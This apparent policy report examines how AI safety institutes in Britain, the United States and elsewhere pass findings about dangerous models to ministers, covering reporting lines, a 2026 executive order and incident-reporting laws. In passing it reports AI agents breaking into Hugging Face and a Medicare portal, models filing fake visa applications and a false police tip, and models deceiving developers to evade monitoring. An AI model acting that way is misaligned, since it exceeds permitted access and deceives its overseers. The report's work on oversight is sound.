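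This is the clearest reporting line that any of the three institutes has had to a minister. It had a named recipient and a subject that mattered to him, but its trigger was a request from a minister who already knew something had gone wrong. Canada's institute is well placed to answer such a request, but it may not report a danger that nobody in the minister's office has asked about.

The episode left OpenAI, not the institute, with something close to a duty to warn. The company told Solomon that it had refined its criteria for when a user's conversations amount to an "imminent and credible risk", and that it would set up direct contacts with Canadian police. The same approach would work for warnings about dangerous models. The institute could agree with the minister on a short list of test results, such as a model breaking into a power grid without human help, and on which official it would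 call the day it saw one. Neither step would need a new law.

In September 2026 Solomon also spoke with his G7 counterparts about setting up an international organisation for AI safety, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The existing network of institutes, which now concentrates on measurement methods, has no rule requiring members to alert one another. If the G7 governments create a new organisation, including such a rule in its founding document would be easier than persuading ten institutes to accept it later.

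## How does a finding reach a British minister or the White House?

No published rule requires UK AISI or CAISI to warn anyone by a set time, so a worrying finding goes up the institute's usual reporting line, where every office can delay or soften it. Both governments changed these reporting lines in 2026. British ministers moved UK AISI into the department that serves the prime minister, and the Trump administration began to bring CAISI's senior staff under White House officials.

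### From UK AISI to the prime minister

In 2023 Ian Hogarth, who chaired the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, reportedly answered directly to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak as well as to the technology secretary. With a reporting line that short, nobody needs a rule about warnings as long as the chair is willing to raise a concern and the prime minister is willing to listen.

The permanent institute that replaced the Taskforce became a directorate, or division, of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A worried director there would normally have written a submission, a short paper that describes a problem and asks a minister to make a decision or take note. Senior officials in the department would read it before it went to the secretary of state's private office, whose staff choose which papers the minister sees that night. If the secretary of state thought the problem serious enough,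 the private office would write to Downing Street. The director could have skipped most of these steps by phoning, but anyone handling the submission could have delayed it by asking for another draft, without breaking a rule.

The Civil Service Code, which has had a statutory basis since 2010, limits what those officials can do. They must not "ignore inconvenient facts or relevant considerations when providing advice". An official who cut the water-treatment result out of a submission about that model would be breaching the code. A breach would be much harder to show if she held back the whole submission for two weeks while colleagues repeated the test, because the code governs the advice officials give and sets no deadline for giving it.

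Since the government broke up the department in July 2026, UK AISI has belonged to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments. Its directors no longer need a secretary of state in a separate department to carry a message to Downing Street. They also now share a department with the National Security Secretariat, the officials who advise the prime minister on threats to the country. In November they wrote to Burnham personally, which shows that they can reach the prime minister directly, though this was easy with one who was happy to read the letter aloud to MPs.

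Personal appointments can also help findings reach a minister faster. In 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, made Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, his adviser on AI. In that role she could tell him about a test result the day she saw it. But such a post depends on the prime minister who created it, as Hogarth's access did.

### The side links

UK AISI's staff also work with other parts of government, so a finding doesn't have to go through the institute's own minister. The government set out most of these links when it renamed the institute in February 2025.

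| Office | Minister it answers to | Finding most likely to interest it |
|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ | Foreign Secretary | A model that can break into networks |
| Defence Science and Technology Laboratory | Defence Secretary | A model that helps people make chemical or biological weapons |
| Home Office, through a joint team on criminal misuse | Home Secretary | A model that makes fraud or child abuse images easier |
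| National Security Secretariat | Prime Minister | A danger that affects several departments |

If several departments know about a result, one nervous official can't easily suppress it. But each department may assume that another has told the prime minister. Since the links rely on cooperation between teams, no official is clearly at fault if nobody has.

The link to the cyber security centre is the most useful because the head of its parent agency, GCHQ, has a statutory power to warn the prime minister. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, the director of GCHQ must report every year to the prime minister and the foreign secretary, and "may at any time report to either of them" on the agency's work. UK AISI's directors have no such power. So if the testers in the water-treatment example share their result with the cyber security centre on Friday afternoon, GCHQ's director can lawfully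 take it to the prime minister whatever other officials think. A finding about biological weapons that goes to the defence laboratory has no equivalent statutory route.

### The Joint Intelligence Committee's early-warning task

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee brings together the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials from the main departments to agree on assessments for ministers. Under its published terms of reference, the committee is to "monitor and give early warning of the development of direct and indirect threats" to British interests. Its remit includes scientific and technical matters as well as defence, terrorism and foreign affairs.

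Read literally, these terms cover AI built by private companies. They make no exception for commercial technology, and a threat can be indirect, so the committee wouldn't have to think that OpenAI or Anthropic meant any harm, only that criminals or a hostile state might use what the company had built. British intelligence analysts have already assessed AI this way. In January 2024 the cyber security centre published an assessment that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, and most of the AI in question came from private firms.

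In practice, the committee would have trouble learning about an unreleased American model. It relies on secret intelligence, diplomatic reporting and open sources, which are good ways to learn about a foreign army. But the leading AI developers are American companies, and by long convention Britain and the United States avoid spying on each other. The committee would therefore depend on whatever the developer chose to publish and whatever UK AISI passed on, and the terms of reference don't require the institute to pass on anything.

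Once the committee has an assessment, its members have something close to a duty to warn. Under the committee's terms, they are to bring to their ministers' attention any assessment that appears "to require operational, planning or policy action", and the chair is responsible for ensuring that the committee does its monitoring and warning work. The terms set no deadline or penalty, and a prime minister could rewrite them because they are not in a statute.

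The committee's history is a reason not to rely on the task too heavily. Lord Franks's official review found that when Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, the committee had not completed a full assessment of the threat since the previous July. The committee had been watching that danger for years. A jump in AI capability at a San Francisco laboratory would be harder to see coming, and analysts might not think of it as an intelligence matter.

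### The June 2026 order

In Washington, the best-defined route for a dangerous finding starts at the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, and mostly bypasses CAISI. President Trump created this route on 2 June 2026 in an order on AI and cybersecurity, *Executive Order 14409* (2026). In May he had called off a ceremony to sign a nearly identical draft after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, lobbied against it overnight, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted."

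The order Trump signed differed from the draft mainly in giving the government up to 30 days, rather than 90, to examine a model before its release. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) treats this as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials worried about regulation.

Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) includes the order's full text. Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the government's cyber defence agency, 60 days to develop classified benchmarks, which are secret tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. They also had to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, since publishing them would show attackers which abilities worry the government and let developers train their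 models on the questions. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether the threshold is too high.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer that joins can ask the government whether its model is over the threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose which trusted partners, such as critical infrastructure companies, will get the model early. Mondaq points out that the order has no criteria for choosing these partners.

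The 30 days count back from the model's release to those partners, which may come well before its public release. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to roughly 50 organisations, and expanded access to about 200 on the day Trump signed the order. With a staged release like that, government testers could finish weeks before most people get the model. But 30 days is only a maximum, so a developer that gave testers its model for three days would still be within the framework.

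Taking part is voluntary. Trump's order bars officials from reading this part of it as authorising any mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model. This rules out the "FDA for AI" that some officials had earlier said they were planning, a reference to the agency that approves medicines. As usual, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a hospital could not sue the NSA for failing to test a model that was later used against it.

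CAISI's part is small, and the order doesn't name it. The three agencies must consult several officials while designing the benchmarks and the framework, including the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models. The list of people to consult on that decision includes two in the White House, the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, but no one from the Commerce Department.

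Whether the White House would hear about a dangerous model depends on an unclear sentence in Trump's order. After directing the agencies to "determine the threshold", Trump wrote that "such a determination" belongs to the NSA's director, in consultation with others, including two White House officials. If that means a decision on each model, the two officials must hear about every model that comes close to the threshold before the NSA decides. This would work much like a duty to warn, even though nobody wrote it as one. If it means only the choice of threshold, the director has to consult them when setting or changing it, but could then designate models without telling them. The first reading fits the order's purpose better, though the second is closer to its grammar.

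If the developer in the water-treatment example had joined the framework, then on the first reading the White House would know about the model before the ten days were up. But if CAISSI had found the break-in under its own agreement with the developer, the order contains no instructions for its director about what to do next.

The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse, working with AI companies and infrastructure operators, to find and confirm software flaws and get them fixed. If the testers reported the flaw that the model had used, the clearinghouse could arrange a repair, which may help the water company more than alerting the president would. The clearinghouse would not deal with the model, though, which might soon find another flaw.

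All of this applies only to cyber capabilities. A model could become far better at designing a biological virus, or at building better models, without coming near the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack, which explains the emphasis on cyber.

Critics disagreed over whether the order did too little or too much. Lennett reported that Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called it a win for the "military-industrial complex" and thought it was voluntary in name only. Both may have a point, because the government can't make a developer hand over a model, but a company that wants government contracts may find it hard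 to refuse.

### CAISSI in late 2026

CAISI, which Biden made the government's main contact for testing, had no permanent director in November 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (8 November), the administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director. The June order does include him, because the Commerce Secretary performs a consulting role through him.

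CAISI gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of UK AISI's budget, which implies that UK AISI gets around $80 million. The Institute for Progress puts CAISI's budget higher, at $15 million, but even then UK AISI has more than five times as much money, even though most of the leading developers are American.

The Associated Press also reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The missing reports seem to be those on how safely particular AI systems performed. Members of Congress began asking why in August, after OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the institute more money and support. NIST still publishes guidance on how to test models and handle incidents. But the missing reports matter more to anyone who wants early notice of a jump in AI capabilities, because they showed what the newest models could do.

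Around the time of the firing in April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help him manage the institute, according to a report in The Information summarised by CNA. The three CAISSI officials due to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

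The Associated Press did not name the White House office that CAISSI's officials were asked to report to informally, or say what they should report. The June order requires the NSA's director to consult two White House officials, Kratsios and Cairncross. If CAISSI now reports to them too, findings about dangerous models from the two main American sources go to the same two people.

### The Super Intelligence Force

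Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The force could also receive findings. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence, whom Trump has told to give priority to foreign AI threats. He now coordinates domestic AI policy as well.

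The White House has released few details of the Super Intelligence Force's work, and most of what outsiders know comes from press reports of its charter. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, members will examine AI risks to banks, energy, transport, farming and emergency services, as well as biological threats and dangers to the water supply. The vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and Vice President JD Vance is a member. None of the press reports mentions a role for CAISI.

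The Force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Counting from the announcement, the deadline is about 1 February 2027, although the administration could extend the Force's work or hand it to an agency, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The report will cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. It may well influence policy, but the White House cannot rely on it to learn of dangers discovered after it is submitted.

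Officials told the Journal that the Force would treat industry as the main manager of AI's risks. Clayton's comments suggest he is as concerned about falling behind as about accidents. He told the newspaper that "the risk of not being first is high", and Bloomberg's *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* quotes him on keeping America's lead and putting the interests of its people first. A tester with bad news about an American model would be taking it to someone whose job includes keeping that model ahead of its rivals. Clayton might listen more closely because a leader has a lot to lose from a disaster, but he might also think a warning premature.

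Trump has separately commissioned a study of AI's risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, the White House told the Associated Press. The council can take evidence from anyone, but the study will reach Trump through David Sacks, one of the council's chairs. Sacks helped to stop the May draft of the June order and has dismissed one modest testing plan as the work of doomers. He is also an outside participant in the Force.

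The Force's strongest step so far concerned companies. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted fake visa applications to the State Department and sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a killing. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the Force responded that AI companies had a national security obligation to report such incidents at once and repair the damage. The Force also said it would not tolerate late reports, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI*, but it named no penalty.

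The source of the obligation is unclear. Under the Force's charter, members are to consider whether AI companies should have a legal duty to notify the government of breaches and hacking, which suggests the administration doesn't think a general duty exists yet. Companies may comply anyway because Clayton has the president's backing. But their compliance, like the informal reporting at CAISSI, would depend on who holds the office and how much they care.

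The Justice Department is the only other agency known to have set up a formal link to the Force. On 5 November it announced its own task force, which serves as its main point of contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecutors are to notify this task force, when it asks, about new investigations involving AI. This gives news of a crime committed with a model a clear route to the Force, but there is no sign of a similar route for a test result showing that somebody could soon use a model to commit one.

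### More influence or less independence?

Supporters of bringing CAISSI closer to the White House argue that the move would make it more prominent and might bring it more money. In the Commerce Department the institute is a small unit with a temporary head, and a finding has to pass through NIST and the Secretary before it reaches anybody who can act across the government. Officials who work near Kratsios and Cairncross can tell them about a result the same afternoon, which is a real advantage when a warning is urgent. The people who hear from the NSA about cyberattacks could also hear from these officials about dangers that the June order leaves out, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons.

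Critics worry about muted findings and also fear that the White House is politicising decisions about dangers from cyberattacks to biological weapons, the Associated Press reported. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts in charge of the work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, sees a wider pattern in which the administration treats model safety as a national security matter, and therefore a secret one, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

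Reporting to the President can't be the whole problem, because Biden's 2024 memorandum also required the institute to do that, and few people called it a threat to the institute's independence. But the memorandum specified what each report had to contain and when it was due, whereas the current request is informal. An official can leave something out of a conversation without anybody noticing, and a listener who would rather not act can later say he didn't understand how serious it was.

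The critics' worry is more serious now that CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations. While it published them, an official who played down a finding in private risked being contradicted by the public report. Now outsiders have nothing to compare with what she told the White House. UK AISI has also moved close to its prime minister, but it still publishes its research, so British ministers would find it harder to keep an awkward trend quiet.

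Staff may also be afraid to report bad news. The former officials who described the arrangement asked for anonymity to protect people still at CAISSI from reprisals. That is only indirect evidence, and the Associated Press gave no reason for the director's firing in April, after just days in the job. But staff who saw that firing, and whose former colleagues fear reprisals, might well wait for a second test before bringing bad news to the White House.

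So the move probably makes warnings faster when officials want to give them and the president's advisers want to hear them, and easier to lose when either side doesn't. Congress would have trouble finding out whether a warning had got through, because an informal conversation leaves no document to ask for. When a published report stops appearing, members can at least ask why, as they did in August.

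## What do the institutes get to see, and who must tell them?

Most of what the institutes know comes from AI developers, who choose to let testers examine some of their models. Developers also have to report certain events by law, but of the six institutes only the EU AI Office receives these reports directly. The British and American institutes learn about new models mainly through agreements that a developer can leave.

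### What developers agree to share

The American institute made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It has since renegotiated both as updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Such a memorandum normally records what two parties intend to do without giving either a claim in court. At Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, several leading developers agreed that governments should test new models before and after release. The full agreements don't appear to be public, so outsiders have to infer the terms from announcements.

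The most informative announcement is CAISI's from May 2026, about its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Staff can test models before and after release and do research with the developers. Developers frequently hand over versions with weaker safeguards or none. This matters because a public chatbot may refuse to write an attack that it is able to write. A minister needs to know about that ability, since somebody may later find a way round the refusal.

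Testers can share what they find within the government. Officials from other agencies may take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes. An Energy Department expert who saw a model break into a power station's controls during a test could probably tell her superiors without waiting for CAISI's director. But the announcement doesn't mention a deadline for telling anyone or a plan to tell the public.

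It doesn't mention a minimum length for the tests either. Testers need time, because a model often does far better once they have worked out how to instruct it and which tools to give it. If they have three days and the model fails to break into anything, they may not know whether it is incapable or they needed more time. When the British and American institutes published their joint tests of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024, they cautioned that they had limited time and resources. The 30-day window in President Trump's June order belongs to a separate scheme and is a maximum.

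The developer also decides which model to hand over and when. Companies have reasons to cooperate, since expert testing helps them fix their products and refusing would look bad. Those reasons are weakest when a company is hurrying to release a model before a rival does, which is also when its own testing is most likely to be rushed.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh instead propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to AI companies, funded by a voluntary fee from companies. These auditors would be harder to influence than ones the company had picked, though a company that didn't opt in could still keep its models to itself. Garcia and Siegel Singh slightly overstate the problem when they say that claims about AI safety rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves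 or buy from firms they have picked, because CAISI has tested dozens of models and doesn't work for the companies. But CAISI has stopped publishing how particular models performed, so customers now mostly rely on the developer's word.

### What developers must report

The laws below require developers to report, whether or not they have an agreement with an institute.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Is the recipient a safety institute? |
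|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A serious incident, such as a death or major disruption to infrastructure | "Without undue delay" in the Act; two to fifteen days in the code | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | No |
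| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Department of Financial Services | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Training a model with more computing power than a set threshold | Left to a ministerial notice | Science minister | No, although the minister can run one |

SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois, SB 315 (Ziosi et al., 2026, *Trust but Verify*). Britain, Japan and Canada have no law requiring developers to report dangerous models to their institutes. The American federal government has no such law either, and the Super Intelligence Force is still considering whether to recommend one.

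The EU's reporting rule applies to models with systemic risk. Companies can show that they comply by following the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, and those that sign it accept fixed deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

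California's legislators set a much higher bar. The text of the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the European threshold. It lists four critical safety incidents:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and somebody dies or is injured as a result
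- a "catastrophic risk" causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is injured
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe

Catastrophic risk means the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). For a company with annual sales of $20 billion, that is 0.005 percent of revenue, so the fine alone is unlikely to make it report. The state would also struggle to notice a missing report. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that Brad Carson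 leads, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the attorney general to rely on the press, whistleblowers and his own suspicions.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The Wikipedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the same four kinds of incident as the Californian law, so New York will receive the same kinds of report, but sooner.

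It makes some sense to send reports to California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's financial regulator, because both know how to handle urgent messages. The California office runs a warning centre that is open day and night, and the New York regulator already makes banks and insurers report cyber incidents within 72 hours. But neither tests frontier models, so their officials would need help to judge whether a developer's account of an incident was complete.

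California requires developers to report incidents to its emergency office, which "may" send the reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government but doesn't have to. The American institute could therefore see a report if the office chose to share it, but UK AISI isn't on the list. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the governor and the legislature a yearly report of anonymous, aggregated information, which is too general and too late for an urgent danger.

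Article 32 of South Korea's AI law, as the National Assembly passed it in 2024, requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks, set up a system for dealing with accidents, and submit the results to the science minister. It sets no separate deadline for telling the minister about an accident. The minister is responsible for the institute, so he could share the submissions with its staff, whose listed tasks include helping with Article 32.

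### Capabilities that have not yet caused harm

Suppose the developer in the water-treatment example, not the institute, had run the test and watched its unreleased model break into the control system. SB 53 would not require the developer to file an incident report, because nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. More generally, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, companies don't have to tell the emergency office about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law also doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation, so an independent tester who saw the break-in would risk her contract by reporting it.

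California's legislators had wanted more than this. In the law's opening findings, they wrote of a need to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks", and said that incident reports would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". But three of the four triggers for a report require harm. The fourth, deception, doesn't, so it comes closest to covering a capability. It excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. That exclusion is sensible, since a company that had to report every lie it elicited might stop looking for them, but it means that no report is due for deception found in the tests most likely to reveal it.

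SB 53's threshold for reporting incidents is high. When OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face over the summer, the state said the incident didn't meet it, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report incidents that clearly increased the risk of a critical harm, for instance because a model acted on its own in a way no user had requested. It might have covered the break-in, but someone would still have had to argue that hacking a software platform made mass casualties or half a billion dollars of damage more likely.

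Officials can still learn about a capability before it causes harm, because some laws also require reports on a schedule. In California, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a model, but can redact parts for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety. In the example, the public might learn about the break-in on release day, ten days after the test. Signatories of the EU's code give the AI Office a fuller report by the time the model goes on the market, and must revise it if something undermines their conclusion that the risks are acceptable.

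Another provision of the same code comes closest to giving advance notice of a capability jump. Signatories must estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their existing models have reached, and explain their assumptions. The AI Office gets to see the document that contains these estimates. An official who compared several companies' estimates from year to year could see whether the expected dates were all getting closer, and could tell Commissioner Virkkunen well before any test result. But each company makes its own estimate and may have reason to give a later date, since an early one could invite closer scrutiny. Not every company has signed the code, and Meta refused to in 2025.

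Outside these provisions, a developer that discovers something alarming between scheduled reports can mostly decide for itself whether to mention it. The interval can be long relative to the pace of AI progress. UK AISI measured a doubling time of five months for the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete, and at that rate the length grows by about half in three months.

### The Medicare breach

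Reporting can be slow even after a clear incident, as it was in Australia in 2026. An OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, while trying to answer a research question about spending on skin medicines. The dates below come from documents the Australian government tabled in parliament in November, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* covers those documents in detail.

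| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
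| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, tell the signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 17 September | The minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, asks for an urgent meeting | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear about it | 92 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives one more day between the breach and the email because it was still 18 June in the United States when the breach happened.

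Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the breach for the first 54 days of the delay. The company found it only when it reviewed old training and testing runs after the Hugging Face incident. Only better monitoring would have shortened this part of the delay, because legal reporting deadlines start when the company discovers the problem.

The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI said it had spent them "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. If they had applied from 12 August, New York's 72-hour rule would have required OpenAI to report by 15 August, and California's 15-day rule by 27 August. But neither law would have covered a breach in which nobody was hurt, and a report to either state would not have notified the Australian government.

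Checking first has some merit. Services Australia needed five days to confirm that the flaw was real, and its staff sometimes receive hoaxes at that address. A company that reported every suspicion would take up a good deal of officials' time. But OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, didn't defend the delay when he appeared before a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and that it would support mandatory reporting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). By then OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. That is a much better practice, but OpenAI adopted it under heavy public pressure and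 could drop it.

The government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. On 19 September an official in Gallagher's office texted Services Australia to ask whether it had involved the AI Safety Institute. It hadn't, because its staff had been busy checking and fixing the flaw. The official suggested advising the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute's general manager contacted the agency soon afterwards. Australia's institute is not one of the six, but the same thing could easily happen in London. The agency that suffers the breach has the information but is busy dealing with the breach, and nobody in particular is responsible for telling the testers.

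### Models that stay inside the company

The Medicare agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Models like that are the hardest for an institute to see, and may also be the most capable in existence at the time.

CAISI's agreements provide for "pre-deployment" evaluations, so a company that never plans to deploy a model could argue in good faith that it has nothing to hand over. CAISI has tested some models that remain unreleased, but the companies might have planned to release them and then changed their minds. Testing every internal model would be impractical, because developers produce many versions during training and discard most of them.

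In the EU, the Commission learns early about a large training run, but its rules do not generally apply to testing inside a company before release. California's SB 53 addresses internal models more directly. Large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. This is better than nothing, but a company that hasn't made an assessment has nothing to summarise. It is also unclear whether "internal use" includes training and testing, which is when the Medicare breach happened.

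OpenAI has since asked California to close part of this gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the law to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, to catch behavior that could breach an outsider's security. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November the state published its own recommendations for new legislation, including ongoing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies.

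Secrecy rules are another obstacle. California's emergency office must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The office may send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the governor or the federal government, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the summaries. An official could therefore read in a summary that a company's internal model had become dangerous and have no express authority to tell the American institute, whose staff might be the only people in the government able to test it.

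## Have the institutes warned anyone in practice?

UK AISI has given warnings several times. In 2026 its findings reached ministers, a regulator and company boards, sometimes within days. But most of the findings described what testers had just measured, and ministers or the National Cyber Security Centre usually told people what to do about it. The American institute's public warnings have mostly concerned Chinese models. The first public news of the July break-in at Hugging Face came from Hugging Face itself.

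### From a trends report to a ministers' letter

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, drew on two years of testing more than 30 models. The best models could finish apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. Their success rate on self-replication tests rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. The staff called their eight-month doubling time for cyber tasks an upper bound, so they already suspected that progress might be faster.

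The report was public, was not addressed to anyone in particular, and covered models released by October 2025. UK AISI told readers that it "should not be read as a forecast", although its staff also thought the trend might plausibly lead to artificial general intelligence in the coming years. The science department, DSIT, added in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the report was not meant to make policy recommendations. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), ministers would use the report to inform policy, and the institute already shared its findings with AI companies, national security bodies and foreign partners. The government didn't announce any specific step in response.

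Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026. UK AISI had tested it before release and published its results on 13 April, according to MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026). In one test, the model had to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, a task that the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also solved 73 percent of expert-level tasks that no model could solve before April 2025.

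In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. AISI declined to say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It advised organisations to install updates, control access and keep logs, and wrote that "future frontier models will be more capable still."

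Two days later Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, then the security minister, turned the results into a warning in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They reported that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, and told firms to prepare for them to "rapidly increase over the next year". They asked boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting and to sign up for the cyber security centre's alert service. The letter told a specific audience what to expect, roughly when, and what to do about it, but it came from ministers, with UK AISI supplying the evidence.

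The head of the cyber security centre then wrote a similar letter in the Financial Times, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). In *Ofcom letter to operators of an essential service*, Black told companies supervised by the communications regulator to follow the centre's advice, and linked to both the institute's results and the ministers' letter. Jarvis cited the test again a week later at a security conference, in the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026).

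A letter from two ministers usually takes more than two days to draft and clear, so Kendall and Jarvis had probably heard the results before the institute published them. If so, the private route worked well, though no rule required it. In Canada, by contrast, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, went to the company. His officials met Anthropic on 13 April, and he planned to meet the company the next day (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI Minister to meet with Anthropic on cyber risks*).

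Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions the argument that the alarm was overdone because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cyber tests and caused no catastrophe when it came out. That is a fair objection to anyone who predicted immediate disaster, but Kendall and Jarvis had only told companies to get ready for the year ahead.

### An estimate that changed in private

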